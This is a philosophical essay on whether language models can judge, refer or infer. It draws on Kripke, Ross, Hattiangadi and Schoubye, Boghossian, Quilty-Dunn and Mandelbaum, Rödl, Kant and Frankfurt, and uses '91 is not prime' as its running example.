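The same argument applies to "prime". Call a number "quime" if it is prime and has fewer than a trillion trillion digits, or if it is longer than that and ends in 7. The number 91 is neither prime nor quime. If a model answered "No" about 91 and correctly answered every other such question it ever received, its answers would fit both words, because none of the numbers would be long enough to distinguish them. Its answers alone therefore can't establish that it thinks 91 is not prime, rather than not quime.

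Kripke presented the puzzle as a threat to the very idea of meaning. Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, turned it into an argument that thinking is not a physical process. Feser gives the basic structure:

1. All formal thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. So no formal thinking is a physical process.

Formal thinking, which includes arithmetic and logic, is determinate if it has one definite form and no form that conflicts with it. Ross argued that when a woman squares 4, she does something that would work for any number, and that this is true of the single act, whatever she calculates later. Suppose she also reasons that if 7 divides 91 then 91 is not prime, that 7 does divide 91, and that 91 is therefore not prime. Her reasoning is valid only if it has a form that could never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. If what she did were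 equally an instance of some unreliable form, and no fact settled which form it had, it wouldn't be valid reasoning.

For the second premise, Ross relied on functions like quus, adjusted so that they differ from addition only after the machine has stopped working. Running the machine for longer wouldn't settle which function it computes, because even an infinite series of correct answers might cover only the even numbers and leave open what the machine would have done with the odd ones. Ross insisted that the physical facts don't determine a function at all, not just that people can't find out which one it is. He concluded that the machine isn't computing any of them, and wrote that it "adds the way puppets walk." On this view, a child who gets a sum wrong may still be adding, even though a machine that always gets it right isn't.

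If this argument works against calculators, it seems to work equally well against brains, which are also physical objects that make mistakes and eventually stop working. Kripke himself asked what could determine which program a human organism is running, and whether it computes plus or quus. People can obviously add, so one might conclude that the argument is flawed.

Ross accepted that brains can't add either and concluded that people are more than physical objects. Some critics prefer to say that people, too, only simulate addition. Ross thought this was unacceptable because it would mean that nobody has ever reasoned validly or done any mathematics. He also thought it was self-defeating, because anyone who says "I don't really add" must have a definite idea of what addition is, and having that idea requires the determinate thinking that they deny.

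This is a good answer to somebody who claims that people never add. It is less effective against somebody who says that people do add, and that some physical fact about them makes this true. David Lewis, for example, held that some properties and functions are objectively more natural than others, and that this favours plus over quus when both fit what a person does. Ross would reply that the physical facts fit both functions equally well, but on Lewis's view naturalness counts as well as fit.

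Adding an immaterial mind doesn't obviously solve the puzzle either, since the man's memories and inner speech fitted quus as well as his behaviour did. Feser responds that Kripke's sceptic is considering sensations and mental images, which Ross would have counted as bodily anyway. Feser thinks that grasping a concept is different, and is determinate in a way that no image could be. But this doesn't explain how anyone grasps addition rather than quaddition. If an immaterial intellect can be determinate without further explanation, it isn't clear why a brain can't be.

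Ross's argument also applies to all physical things, not only machines, so anyone who thinks that people judge with their brains can't use it to show that language models don't judge. If the argument is sound, no computer could ever judge, whatever experiments on language models show.

### Are a model's words meaningless?

People disagree not only about whether a machine understands anything but also about whether the text it produces means anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a chatbot's output has no meaning, even though it is often useful. They reason that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if somebody produces them with the right intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

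Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case for the first premise with ambiguity. Sita sees something in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is the kind of bat used in sport, and naturally takes her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that she has still said something false. If so, her intention settled what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently. "91 is not prime" is ambiguous too, because it could mean that petrol with an octane rating of 91 is not of the best quality.

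They then extend the point to all words. A string of letters means nothing by itself and could belong to any number of possible languages. Conventions give it a meaning in a particular community, but a speaker has to connect with one set of conventions rather than another. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car if the speaker uses British English, but about footwear in Canada. The speaker doesn't have to do any of this consciously. If Sita's thought about a flying animal leads her to say "bat", that is enough of an intention.

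They give several reasons for thinking that language models lack even this. The network processes tokens, which are pieces of text that occur often, whether or not they mean anything. The word "bat" gets the same numerical code whether it refers to an animal or a piece of wood. The same type of network can learn from protein data or brain scans, and nothing in it indicates that its numbers stand for words. Training rewards it for predicting tokens, so any beliefs it has would be about tokens. When Sita gives someone directions to New York University, she may choose between several wordings that all say the same thing, whereas the decoder may draw from tokens that lead to contradictory answers.

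Some of these reasons are better than others. The one about training comes close to the redescription fallacy, since it treats the training objective as a complete description of the system. The one about "bat" is true only of the first stage of processing. As Millière and Buckner explain, a transformer, the standard type of network for language models, starts with a generic list of numbers for each token and revises it layer by layer based on the surrounding words. By the later layers, "bat" will usually have different numbers in a report on cricket than in a report on caves.

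Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that any such numbers remain open to countless interpretations. The same is true of a pattern of activity in Sita's brain, considered alone, yet they do not doubt that her concept of a bat refers to bats. They would need to identify something that gives her concept its content but could not do the same for a model. Having seen bats is an obvious candidate, but it helps less with the concept of 91, since nobody has seen a number.

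Other philosophers reject the first premise because they are externalists, who hold that what a word refers to depends largely on facts outside the speaker's mind. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) describes Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he comes across a false sentence about him. If Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano. It does so even though Luke knows almost nothing about him, because Luke got the word from a community that has long used it that way. A language model also learns from words with such histories, so its words can refer too, provided it counts as part of the community.

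Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that even Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, thought that people who pick up a name must intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides it would be a nice name for a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some such intention may be necessary, but they think it must be very undemanding, because many speakers couldn't describe it. They admit that they see no clear argument either way about whether models can have such an intention.

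Others try to explain meaning without the intention. Millière and Buckner report that Koch (2025) thinks a model's design can replace it, because developers build models to continue existing patterns of use, while Pepp (2025) thinks that mechanical repetition is enough. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) compare models to photocopiers, whose copies are meaningful although the machine intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what Carson meant, because the machine has preserved her text, but they point out that a language model writes new sentences. They imagine people whose language looks exactly like English but means something wildly different. A model trained on those people's texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on English and print the same words, so they argue that the patterns in the text, not its meaning,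 shape the model's output.

An externalist could agree that the weights would be the same but say that the words would still differ in meaning because their histories would differ. But this defence makes meaning depend on something that has no effect on how the model works.

It is also doubtful that such a language is possible for arithmetic. Its speakers would have to write "91 = 7 × 13" and all the other equations just as English speakers do, and have some reason for writing them. The symbols would then have to stand for things that are related to one another exactly as numbers are. Some philosophers think the meaning of many words consists entirely of such relations. Millière and Buckner describe one such proposal, by Piantadosi and Hill (2022), who argue that a concept's meaning comes from its connections with other concepts, and that models can learn these connections from text.

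Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the same pattern of connections can have many interpretations. The rules for the word "and" have the same structure as an electrical circuit that switches on only when both inputs are on, yet nobody thinks the circuit makes a statement. A similar doubt about arithmetic is less serious, because many philosophers of mathematics think the number 91 is nothing more than a place in the structure of numbers, whereas a bat is plainly more than a place in a structure.

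A model's words might also get their meaning from the people who built it. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Koch's view that models inherit the reference of names from their training texts. It argues that training uses those texts as data about which words follow which, much as someone might count the occurrences of "and" in philosophy books without caring what the philosophers meant. Part of the evidence for this is ChatGPT's own description of how it works, which is weak support. But the essay concludes that the outputs can be true or false, because the designers built the system to produce true and relevant sentences. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" displays a truth, though it has no intentions, because it was designed to display the temperature. On this view, an exact duplicate of a language model that came into existence by accident would not be stating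 truths.

This resembles Kripke's point that a machine malfunctions only relative to what its designer intended. The developers had no view about 91, but they didn't need one, just as the thermostat's maker didn't need to know how warm the room would be today.

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton explains content by appealing to users instead of designers. Written notes, maps and scientific models have no minds, but they have content because people draw conclusions from them, check them and correct them. Leighton argues that the output of language models probably belongs in the same category. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that a map has a maker who meant something by it. Leighton would answer that a passer-by who finds a note saying "It's raining" can sensibly take an umbrella, even if whoever wrote it wasn't trying to tell anyone anything.

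### "91 is not prime" on a screen

Suppose a model displays the sentence "91 is not prime". Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that, strictly speaking, these marks mean nothing and so are neither true nor false. They compare a model's output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell out an English sentence. But they allow that a reader can treat the marks as if a competent speaker of English had written them, choose the most sensible interpretation, and form a true belief about 91. They call the meaning the reader supplies "ersatz meaning". The reader may even gain knowledge this way, though not by taking anyone's word for it, because the model has not told her anything.

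They may have left a small gap in their argument. When they discuss the word "tall", they set aside cases where a model's output borrows its meaning from the user's prompt. A user who types "Is 91 prime?" is thinking of the number and of the mathematical sense of "prime". If the model's "No" could borrow its meaning from her question, it would mean that 91 is not prime. Their general argument counts against such borrowing, since the model doesn't intend to answer her.

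Mandelkern and Linzen's view implies that the sentence is about 91 and is true, if the model belongs to the linguistic community. Causal chains don't easily explain how number words refer, because on most views numbers don't cause anything. But an externalist can say that the model's "91" refers to whatever everyone else's "91" refers to, however that reference is established. The sentence is also true on the designer's-intention view, and a model that displayed "91 is prime" would be displaying a falsehood and failing to do what it was designed to do.

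None of these externalists has to say that the model understands the sentence. On their view, words can have meaning even if whoever produces them knows very little. Luke needs to know almost nothing about Peano, and the thermostat knows nothing. A textbook page can contain the true sentence "91 is not prime" without understanding arithmetic. Similarly, Millière and Buckner noted in an earlier paper, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), that even if a model's words refer, it doesn't follow that the model intends to assert anything, or to persuade or deceive anyone.

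Unlike the thermostat, Luke also understands the rest of his sentence and can use it to think about Peano. To find out whether a model is more like Luke, we would have to look at what else it does and what happens inside it. For instance, it might be able to infer from "91 is not prime" that "91 pebbles can be laid out in a rectangle with more than one row", and it might do so because something in the network keeps track of divisors. The sentence on the screen could be good English, and true, even if the model could do none of this.

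## Taking reasons to support a conclusion

Most people can't just see that 91 is not prime. They usually infer it from another belief, such as that 91 = 7 × 13. A chatbot asked whether 91 is prime may also write "91 = 7 × 13" before it writes "No". But one thought can cause another without anyone inferring the second from the first.

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, borrows an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. A man's belief that he sees Aline startles him into dropping his coffee, which stains his shirt, so he comes to believe his shirt is stained. The first belief helped to cause the second, but he didn't infer the second from the first. The cause here was indirect, since it worked through the coffee, but Boghossian's own example is meant to show that a more direct cause wouldn't be enough for inference either. Whenever a habitual depressive thinks "I am having so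 much fun", he immediately thinks about how much suffering there is in the world, but he isn't inferring the second thought from the first. Similarly, a pupil might think "91 is not prime" whenever she sees "7 × 13" only because a teacher made her chant the two together.

### The taking condition

Boghossian says the depressive doesn't take his fun as a reason to believe in the suffering. Frege described inferring as judging something because one is aware that other truths justify it. Boghossian loosens this because people can also infer from false premises, or infer badly. His taking condition is that anyone who infers something must take the premises to support it, and must reach the conclusion for that reason.

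So a woman who infers that 91 is not prime must take the factorisation to show this, and must reach her conclusion because she does. If she had remembered the answer first and only then noticed that the factorisation supports it, she would be right about the factorisation but would not have inferred anything from it.

Boghossian limits the condition to reasoning that a person does consciously and voluntarily. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguishes fast, automatic System 1 thinking from effortful System 2 thinking, and Boghossian says his topic is "System 1.5 and up". In his standard example, a man wakes up, recalls that it rained last night, knows that if it rained the streets are wet, concludes that they are wet, and chooses his shoes accordingly. This takes no effort, but the man does it himself. His brain also constructs a three-dimensional scene from what reaches his eyes. Psychologists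 often call this processing inference, but it is subpersonal, so the condition doesn't cover it.

Boghossian's main reason for the condition is that people reason to find out what their beliefs support, and he can't see how they could do this without some view about what supports what. He adds that the condition explains why a mathematician ought to be worried, while a scientist may not be, if someone points out that their argument makes its conclusion likely but doesn't guarantee it. The reason seems to be that only the mathematician took the premises to guarantee the conclusion. He thinks the condition also explains why nobody could infer Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians over three centuries to prove, directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. On his view, no ordinary person could take the axioms to support the theorem without seeing the proof.

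Boghossian gives responsibility a larger role in a later essay, *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018). When a person infers, she makes one belief her reason for another, and other people can assess that reason and hold her responsible for reasoning well or badly. He excludes "machine inferences" because, he says, people don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning. At most, they hold responsible the people who design, build or use the machines.

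### The tortoise's notebook

It is hard to explain how taking premises to support a conclusion could get anybody to the conclusion. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, published the classic version of the problem in 1895. His characters discuss a triangle, but the number 91 will do as well:

A. 91 = 7 × 13.

B. No number that is the product of two smaller whole numbers is prime.

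Z. 91 is not prime.

The tortoise accepts A and B but doesn't yet accept that Z follows from them, and challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant another claim:

C. If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The tortoise grants C, has Achilles write it down, and still doesn't accept Z. Achilles protests that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The tortoise grants that too, once Achilles has written it down as D. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the tortoise expects several million more.

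Suppose taking A and B to support Z just means believing C. The thinker then has three beliefs instead of two and still has to get from them to Z. If she needs another inference for this, the taking condition requires her to take A, B and C to support Z, which means believing D, and so on. She would have to make infinitely many inferences before reaching Z.

Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, objects to the possible reply that the reasoner follows a rule instead of relying on an extra premise. The rule might be that anyone who may believe p, and may believe "if p then q", may also believe q. Valaris points out that this rule is not about the matter she is reasoning about. To use it, she has to notice that her beliefs fit the pattern and conclude that the rule permits this particular belief, which is the kind of step the rule was supposed to explain. Valaris keeps the taking condition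 and gives up the idea that reasoning is basically following rules.

Immanuel Kant had made a more general point about rules in his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). A rule can't by itself settle which cases fall under it. A second rule could say how to apply the first, but someone would have to apply that rule too. Eventually a person must be able to recognise that a case falls under a rule without consulting another rule. Kant called this ability the power of judgement and considered it a special talent that can be practised but not taught. A doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still blunder because he can't tell which of them applies to the patient or case in front of him. Likewise, a pupil who can recite the definition of "prime" still has to see that 7 × 13 = 91 is relevant to whether 91 is prime.

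Kant's argument shows that some rules must be applied without further rules for applying them, but not that only a mind can do this. A computer's circuits carry out an instruction without looking up how to do so. Kant also thought that examples sharpen judgement where rules can't, and a language model learns mostly from examples. That doesn't settle whether it acquires judgement in this way or only responses that look like judgement.

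In his first paper, Boghossian considered whether taking is a belief, an intuition, or a readiness to cite the premises if asked, and found problems with each option. He was inclined to conclude that rule-following can't be analysed further. Six years later he was more hopeful, and he now holds that taking is, at bottom, a matter of intuition. It vividly seems to the thinker that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, so she doesn't have to infer this. To explain how the intuition then guides her, he describes a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left. Boghossian says this general intention controls the player's stroke without any inference.

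In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies objects that the player must also believe that the ball is coming to his left. His intention and this belief together lead him to hit a backhand now, and that has the form of an inference even if he has no time to think it through. But if Boghossian is right about the player, a general intention and a belief can produce the right stroke with nothing to connect them, and then it isn't clear why beliefs A and B can't produce belief Z in the same way, without any taking.

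### Reasoning without taking

McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, argue that philosophers should drop the taking condition. They distinguish taking premises to support a conclusion, which means representing them as supporting it, from merely treating them as if they did. Someone who sits on a chair treats it as strong enough to hold her, though she may have no thought about its strength. McHugh and Way accept that anyone who infers treats her premises as supporting her conclusion. She is also committed to the premises supporting it, in that she would be irrational if she drew the conclusion while denying or doubting that support. But they hold that she can infer without having any thought about support.

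They also answer Boghossian's arguments for the condition. If nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms, some limit on human thinking can explain why without the taking condition. Appealing to the condition would still leave unexplained why nobody can directly take the axioms to support the theorem. As for the scientist and the mathematician, people can intend to give a proof or to settle for good evidence, but they often reason without any view about which they are doing.

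Hlobil (2014), in *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference*, suggests that the taking condition seems plausible because of an oddity about inference. G. E. Moore noticed that it is strange to say "It's raining, but I don't believe it's raining". It is about as strange to say "91 = 7 × 13, so 91 is not prime, but the factorisation doesn't support that". The taking condition would explain this, since the speaker would have to both accept and reject the same claim about support. McHugh and Way reply that going against one's own view of the evidence is irrational anyway. This is the better explanation because it assumes less. It requires only that a person not deny that her premises support her conclusion, so she may have no opinion about whether they do.

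Smithies argues that the condition doesn't even separate inference from association, which the example of the depressive was meant to do. Suppose the depressive does take his having fun to support the conclusion that there is suffering, and that this leads him by some association to believe that he is the King of Spain. He hasn't inferred that he is the King of Spain. Now suppose the same sort of association leads him to believe instead that there is suffering. He believes the conclusion because he takes his premise to support it, but he still hasn't inferred it. To exclude such cases, the taking would have to cause belief in the conclusion in the right way. Boghossian admits this but doesn't say what the right way is. If he may leave that unexplained, his opponents may also say, without explaining further, that the premises themselves have to cause belief in the conclusion in the right way.

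(Crispin Wright (2012), in a comment on Boghossian's paper, also concludes that the condition should go, partly by comparing inference with rational action.)

### Toddlers, chimpanzees and adults in a hurry

Boghossian wants his account to cover children. In one of his examples, Jack sees Jill's bicycle leaning against a tree while playing hide-and-seek. He thinks she wouldn't have left it there if she were hiding behind that tree, so she must be somewhere else. Jack is clearly reasoning, although he may never have thought about one claim supporting another. Boghossian replies that taking can be tacit, like an experienced user's knowledge of how to unlock a phone. He conjectures that children acquire a rough notion of what follows from what at about three or four, when they learn to distinguish appearance from reality, though he says he doesn't know the research on this.

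Younger children are a harder case. Smithies describes a toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!", and a dog that fetches a ball when it hears somebody at the door. Both seem to know who has arrived, and it is hard to see how they could know this without inferring it. Boghossian excludes animals because he doubts that they control their thinking enough to be responsible for it. Smithies replies that toddlers and dogs also act for reasons, although nobody holds them responsible for what they do, so not being held responsible for their thinking doesn't show that they can't infer.

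*The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology* (Melis, 2026) reviews experiments on chimpanzees. An experimenter hides food in one of two cups behind a screen, then shows the animal that one cup is empty. In a recent study by Engelmann and colleagues, chimpanzees chose the other cup in 95% of trials. They might be reasoning that the food is in one of the two cups and not in the empty one, so it must be in the other. Or they might simply search wherever they haven't yet looked.

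A harder version of the task was designed to distinguish these explanations. It had a single cup that definitely contained food and a pair of cups with food in only one of them. The chimpanzees chose the single cup only 51% of the time, which led Engelmann and colleagues to doubt that the chimpanzees had used logic in the easier task. Melis thinks this doesn't follow, because the harder task also requires comparing a certainty with a 50% chance, which apes find difficult for other reasons. But even if the chimpanzees weren't using strict logic, they used what they had seen to locate food they hadn't seen, and it is doubtful that they thought about whether what they had seen supported a conclusion.

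Melis tries to save a weaker form of the condition. He proposes that a thinker can appreciate that her premises support a conclusion without thinking that they do, if two things are true. She must have stable dispositions to draw conclusions that fit her evidence and to give them up when she loses her grounds. She must also have a feeling that the step is right or doubtful, which affects whether she goes through with it. These feelings don't include a claim like "Z follows from A and B", so he thinks they don't start Carroll's regress.

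Adults also make inferences that they seem not to supervise. In another of Smithies's examples, a man goes to bed wondering whether his friend will cancel tomorrow's bike ride because of the forecast, and wakes up knowing that she will. Boghossian can say that this wasn't person-level reasoning, or that the man merely had an intuition. But the man has this knowledge only because he already knew the forecast and how his friend feels about rain. If he had only been guessing about those things, he wouldn't have woken up knowing that she would cancel.

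The taking condition fits a mathematician checking a proof very well. If it applies to all inference, however, then either the toddler doesn't infer, or she tacitly takes her reasons to support her conclusions, for which nobody has found independent evidence.

### Rules built into a system

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, ask how fast, unconscious thinking can still be inference. They describe an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues (2012), who showed people a sentence of the form "If p then q" for two and a half seconds and then flashed p for a twentieth of a second, too briefly for them to notice it. This made q easier to process. When the researchers flashed q instead, p did not become easier to process. An association between p and q would normally work in both directions, but the logical rule allows only the step from p to q.

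Evidence can also change an inference in a way it can't change an association. If someone learns that bananas are red, and that an elaborate prank had fooled her, she will stop inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana. But an association between two thoughts doesn't go away just because she learns that they have nothing to do with each other. It weakens when she repeatedly encounters one without the other.

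Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call the basic kind of inference a bare inferential transition. A step from one mental state to another is of this kind if:

1. both states have parts that combine like the words in a sentence;
2. a rule built into the system leads from states with the structure of the first to states with the structure of the second; and
3. nothing else is responsible for the step.

A rule is built in if the system follows it unless something at a lower level interferes, such as a memory limit or an injury. The system doesn't have to represent the rule or believe it, so the account avoids Carroll's regress. The tortoise can go on granting hypotheticals for Achilles to write down because nothing makes him move from them to Z. A system with the right rule built in comes to accept Z because it accepts A and B.

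The rules must be logical, depending on the form of a thought and not on its subject. The step from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" is therefore an inference only if the thinker also uses the thought that red things are coloured. Likewise, to infer from the factorisation that 91 is not prime, a thinker also needs something like B.

A rich inferential transition is one that the thinker is also disposed to endorse. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that bare transitions are enough for implicit taking and use rich ones to explain explicit taking. A further question about judgement is whether endorsing a step also requires being conscious of oneself as making it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum don't claim to explain how inference justifies beliefs, which is one of Boghossian's main concerns, so they and Boghossian are partly addressing different questions. But their account shows that there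 is room between mere association and deliberate reasoning for a kind of inference that a machine could in principle carry out.

### A model that shows its working

Very different processes could lead a language model to write "91 = 7 × 13" and then "No", and the accounts disagree about only some of those processes.

| What produces the "No" | Boghossian | Smithies | Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum |
|---|---|---|---|
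| The model had the answer stored, and the factorisation made no difference | Not inferred | Not inferred | Not inferred |
| The factorisation triggers "No" by association | Not inferred | Not inferred | Not inferred |
| A built-in logical rule leads from A and B to Z | Not inferred, unless there is also a taking | Inferred, if the whole model and not just a part of it represents A, B and Z | Bare inference |
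| The same, and the model is disposed to endorse the step | Not inferred, unless the taking helps to produce Z | As above | Rich inference |
| The model represents A and B as supporting Z, and reaches Z because of this | Meets the taking condition if the whole model does the representing, but he excludes machines anyway | As above | Inferred, if a built-in rule also makes the step |

(McHugh and Way would probably agree with Smithies in most of these cases, since they also place inference at the personal level and don't require taking.)

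The model could plausibly have stored the answer, because 91 is a common example in discussions of primes, and a model's answer can be fixed before it prints one. In that case the factorisation may be a good proof without being the reason the model gave its answer, like a proof that a pupil writes out after looking up the answer at the back of the book.

A simple association is easier to detect. A model that had only learned to write "not prime" after a multiplication would also write it after "97 = 1 × 97", although 97 is prime. A model that gets this right has distinguished the two kinds of product, but it may still be relying on a more refined association, so passing this test wouldn't establish a bare inference. A bare inference would require the network's internal states to have sentence-like parts, and a rule that operates on those parts whatever the subject. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum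 assume that human thoughts have such parts, which some researchers dispute. The text a model writes has them, but we can infer little from that about the states that produced it.

It probably doesn't matter that a network would have learned its rule in training. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum define a built-in rule by how the system would move between representations, and say nothing about how it came to work that way. Telling the model to answer "Yes" to everything doesn't necessarily disable the rule. It may change only what the model prints, just as a person can follow an instruction to say something she doesn't think.

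The model might also write "91 = 7 × 13, *so* 91 is not prime". Boghossian thinks that when people say "so", they show that they take their premises to justify their conclusion, while McHugh and Way think the word may only show that they are making an inference. A model could produce "so" for neither reason, since it is a likely word after an equation in a worked answer.

Asking the model why it answered "No" has a similar weakness. It would very likely cite the factorisation. But Boghossian denies that being ready to cite a reason makes it one's reason, because whether it is one's reason depends on what led to the belief at the time. He says a person's answer can be very good evidence of what led to the belief. A model's answer is weaker evidence, because the model can work out a good justification for "No" from the question alone, whatever produced the original answer.

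Boghossian's exclusion of machines doesn't depend on any of these details. If tacit taking is enough for a four-year-old, he can't rule out a model merely because nobody finds an explicit thought about support inside it. He has to rely on responsibility and the control he thinks it requires, meaning that the thinker could have reasoned differently if she had thought it desirable. A model's written reasoning, however correct, wouldn't show that it has this control, but the toddler who says "Dada!" may not have it either.

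## Judgement as making up one's own mind

A woman who wants to know whether she believes that 91 is prime will usually think about 91 rather than about herself. She tries dividing it by 7, gets 13, and answers that she doesn't believe 91 is prime.

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the British philosopher Gareth Evans observed that someone who wants to say whether he thinks there will be a third world war has to consider the same things as someone who wants to say whether there will be one. Philosophers call this transparency, because people seem to look straight through the question about their belief to the question about the world. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the American philosopher Richard Moran connected transparency with making up one's mind. On his account, a woman who is asked whether she believes that 91 is prime settles whether it is prime, rather than discovering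 a belief she already had. She then avows her belief, which means that she states it as the person who has settled the question.

Some philosophers think that all judgement involves a first-person standpoint of this kind. They say that to judge is to know that one is judging, so nothing that lacks such a standpoint can judge, however reliably it answers.

### Avowing and reporting

People can also learn about their beliefs from evidence. *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge* describes a pundit who says that a third world war is coming and then has to explain how she knows she believes this. She replies that her judgements usually express her beliefs, so her answer is good evidence that she has this one. Matthew Boyle, a philosopher who has developed Moran's ideas, says that if he received such a report, he would "demand to speak to the believer herself".

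Sometimes a person can report an attitude only as a fact about their psychology. *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness* (Rousse, 2026) takes an example from Boyle in which someone discovers from her own behaviour that she has an implicit bias, although she rejects it whenever she thinks about it. She can report that she has the bias, but she can't avow it.

In the earlier example, the network gave "No" a probability of 0.73. If engineers fed this number back to the model and it printed "I lean towards 'No'", the report might be accurate, but it would be like the pundit's. A chatbot asked whether it believes that 91 is prime is more likely to write out the factorisation and say that it doesn't. This answer doesn't show whether the chatbot has made up its mind, though it looks like transparency, because people write this way and the model has learned from what they write.

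Transparency is also puzzling in people. "91 is not prime" is not about the woman, and it was true before she was born. How can it entitle her to say "I believe that 91 is not prime"? Moran answers that what she believes is up to her, in the sense that she settles it by weighing the reasons. The German philosopher Sebastian Rödl answers more radically that she has no step to take from the first claim to the second.

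### Rödl's one act of mind

In *Self-Consciousness and Objectivity* (2018), Rödl holds that judging something and thinking it valid to judge it are one act. When the woman judges that 91 is not prime, she does not then approve of her judgement in a second act.

Rödl starts from the objectivity of judgement. Whether someone is right to judge that 91 is not prime depends only on what she judges, not on anything about her, whereas whether she is right to order fish may depend on whether she likes fish. So she needs to consider only the claim itself to see that judging it is correct. Rödl concludes that a judgement is itself the thought of its own validity.

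Stang (2021), reviewing the book in *Self-Consciousness and Objectivity, by Sebastian Rödl*, thinks this shows at most that whoever judges something takes it to be true. Stang raises two difficulties for Rödl's much stronger claim that "91 is not prime" and "I judge that 91 is not prime" are the same judgement. First, a modest person accepts that she might judge that 91 is prime and be wrong. If "I judge that 91 is prime" were the same judgement as "91 is prime", she would be accepting that 91 might be both prime and not prime. Second, everyone can agree that either 91 is prime or it isn't. On Rödl's claim, this seems to become "either I judge that 91 is prime or I judge that it isn't", which is false of a pupil who hasn't worked it out.

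Rödl could reply that the two are the same only when they are whole judgements, not when they are parts of longer ones. But that would bring back Frege's distinction between content and force, which Rödl rejects.

In *One Act of Mind*, O'Brien worries about a regress. If judging that 91 is not prime contains judging that one judges it, then that second judgement contains a third, and so on without end. According to *Frege, the self-consciousness of judgement, and the indefinability of truth* (2021), the regress never starts, because a self-conscious act is a single act and not one act directed at another. O'Brien anticipates this kind of reply and sees a problem with it. Suppose the woman judged yesterday that 91 was prime. To understand her mistake, she has to say that she did judge this and that it was false. O'Brien doubts that she could make sense of having been wrong if the claim about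 her and the claim about 91 had the same meaning.

Rödl would deny that any of this is a disagreement. He says he offers no theses or arguments and only puts into words "what anyone always already knows" in judging. On his view, critics who think they reject what he says are using words without meaning. This makes him hard to refute, but it also means his book gives someone who doubts that judgement is self-conscious no independent reason to believe him.

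A weaker and more plausible claim is that judgement always involves knowing that one judges, even if these are two thoughts and not one. It would equally rule out judgement by a machine without that knowledge. In *Reading Rödl* (Conant and Mulder, 2024), a collection of essays on the book, Ram Neta accepts that thinking something involves thinking that one thinks it but doesn't see why the two must be identical. Stang similarly suggests that both might be parts of one larger consciousness.

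### Kant's "I think"

The most influential explanation of why a thought about 91 should involve any thought of oneself comes from Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*, where he wrote that the "I think" must be able to accompany all my representations, which include perceptions and images as well as thoughts. Boyle (2005), whose doctoral dissertation defends a version of this claim, explains that a representation that the "I think" could not accompany would be "nothing to me" as a thinking being. The "I think" need only be *able* to accompany them, so people don't have to keep reminding themselves that they are thinking.

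Kant asked how separate representations come to belong together. Suppose one man knows that 91 = 7 × 13, and another knows that no product of two smaller whole numbers is prime. Neither can infer from this that 91 is not prime, and the two men together do not form a third thinker who can. One person has to know both facts and apply them to the same question. Kant thought that I call my representations mine only because I can combine them in one consciousness. Otherwise I would have "as many-coloured and various a self" as the representations themselves.

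Rousse stresses that the "I think" represents the standpoint from which someone judges, not an extra layer of self-monitoring. A model would not have such a standpoint merely because it logged its own activity or printed "I think" before every answer.

The example of the two men shows that a single thinker must have both premises, but not that the thinker must also be able to think of itself as having them. Kant's defenders would say that premises aren't reasons *for* a thinker who can't do this. Their claim is close to the taking condition, and anyone who thinks toddlers can infer will have similar doubts about it.

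### Frankfurt's wanton

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes a creature that selects without endorsing, although he is writing about desires. He observes that people have desires about their desires. He imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better, but doesn't want to act on it. Other people want a particular desire to be the one that moves them. A man might, for example, want his wish to concentrate on his work to win out over his other wishes. Frankfurt calls this kind of desire a second-order volition and thinks that such volitions are essential to being a person. He calls a creature that has desires but no second-order volitions a wanton.

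He compares two addicts who always give in. One hates his addiction and struggles against it, so when he takes the drug, he loses to a desire he has sided against. The other is a wanton. He may also both want the drug and want to avoid it, but he doesn't care which desire wins.

A language model with greedy decoding looks rather like the wanton. It outputs whichever answer has the higher score, and on this view nothing in the system endorses either one.

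But endorsing a belief differs from endorsing a desire. Suppose a woman badly wants not to believe that her brother lied to her, but the evidence convinces her. She has judged that he lied, and she would say so if asked. If endorsing a belief meant wanting to have it, she would be like the unwilling addict, and the belief wouldn't really be hers. Someone could also want to believe that 91 is prime without endorsing that belief. The relevant question about a belief is whether it is true, and the woman answers it by considering her brother, not what she would prefer to believe.

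Some desires resemble beliefs in this respect. Rousse, following Moran, distinguishes hunger from desires that depend on a judgement, such as wanting to learn the drums because it seems worthwhile. A person who stopped thinking it worthwhile would normally lose the desire. Among believers, the person with the implicit bias is probably the closest to the unwilling addict, because her bias persists even though she rejects it.

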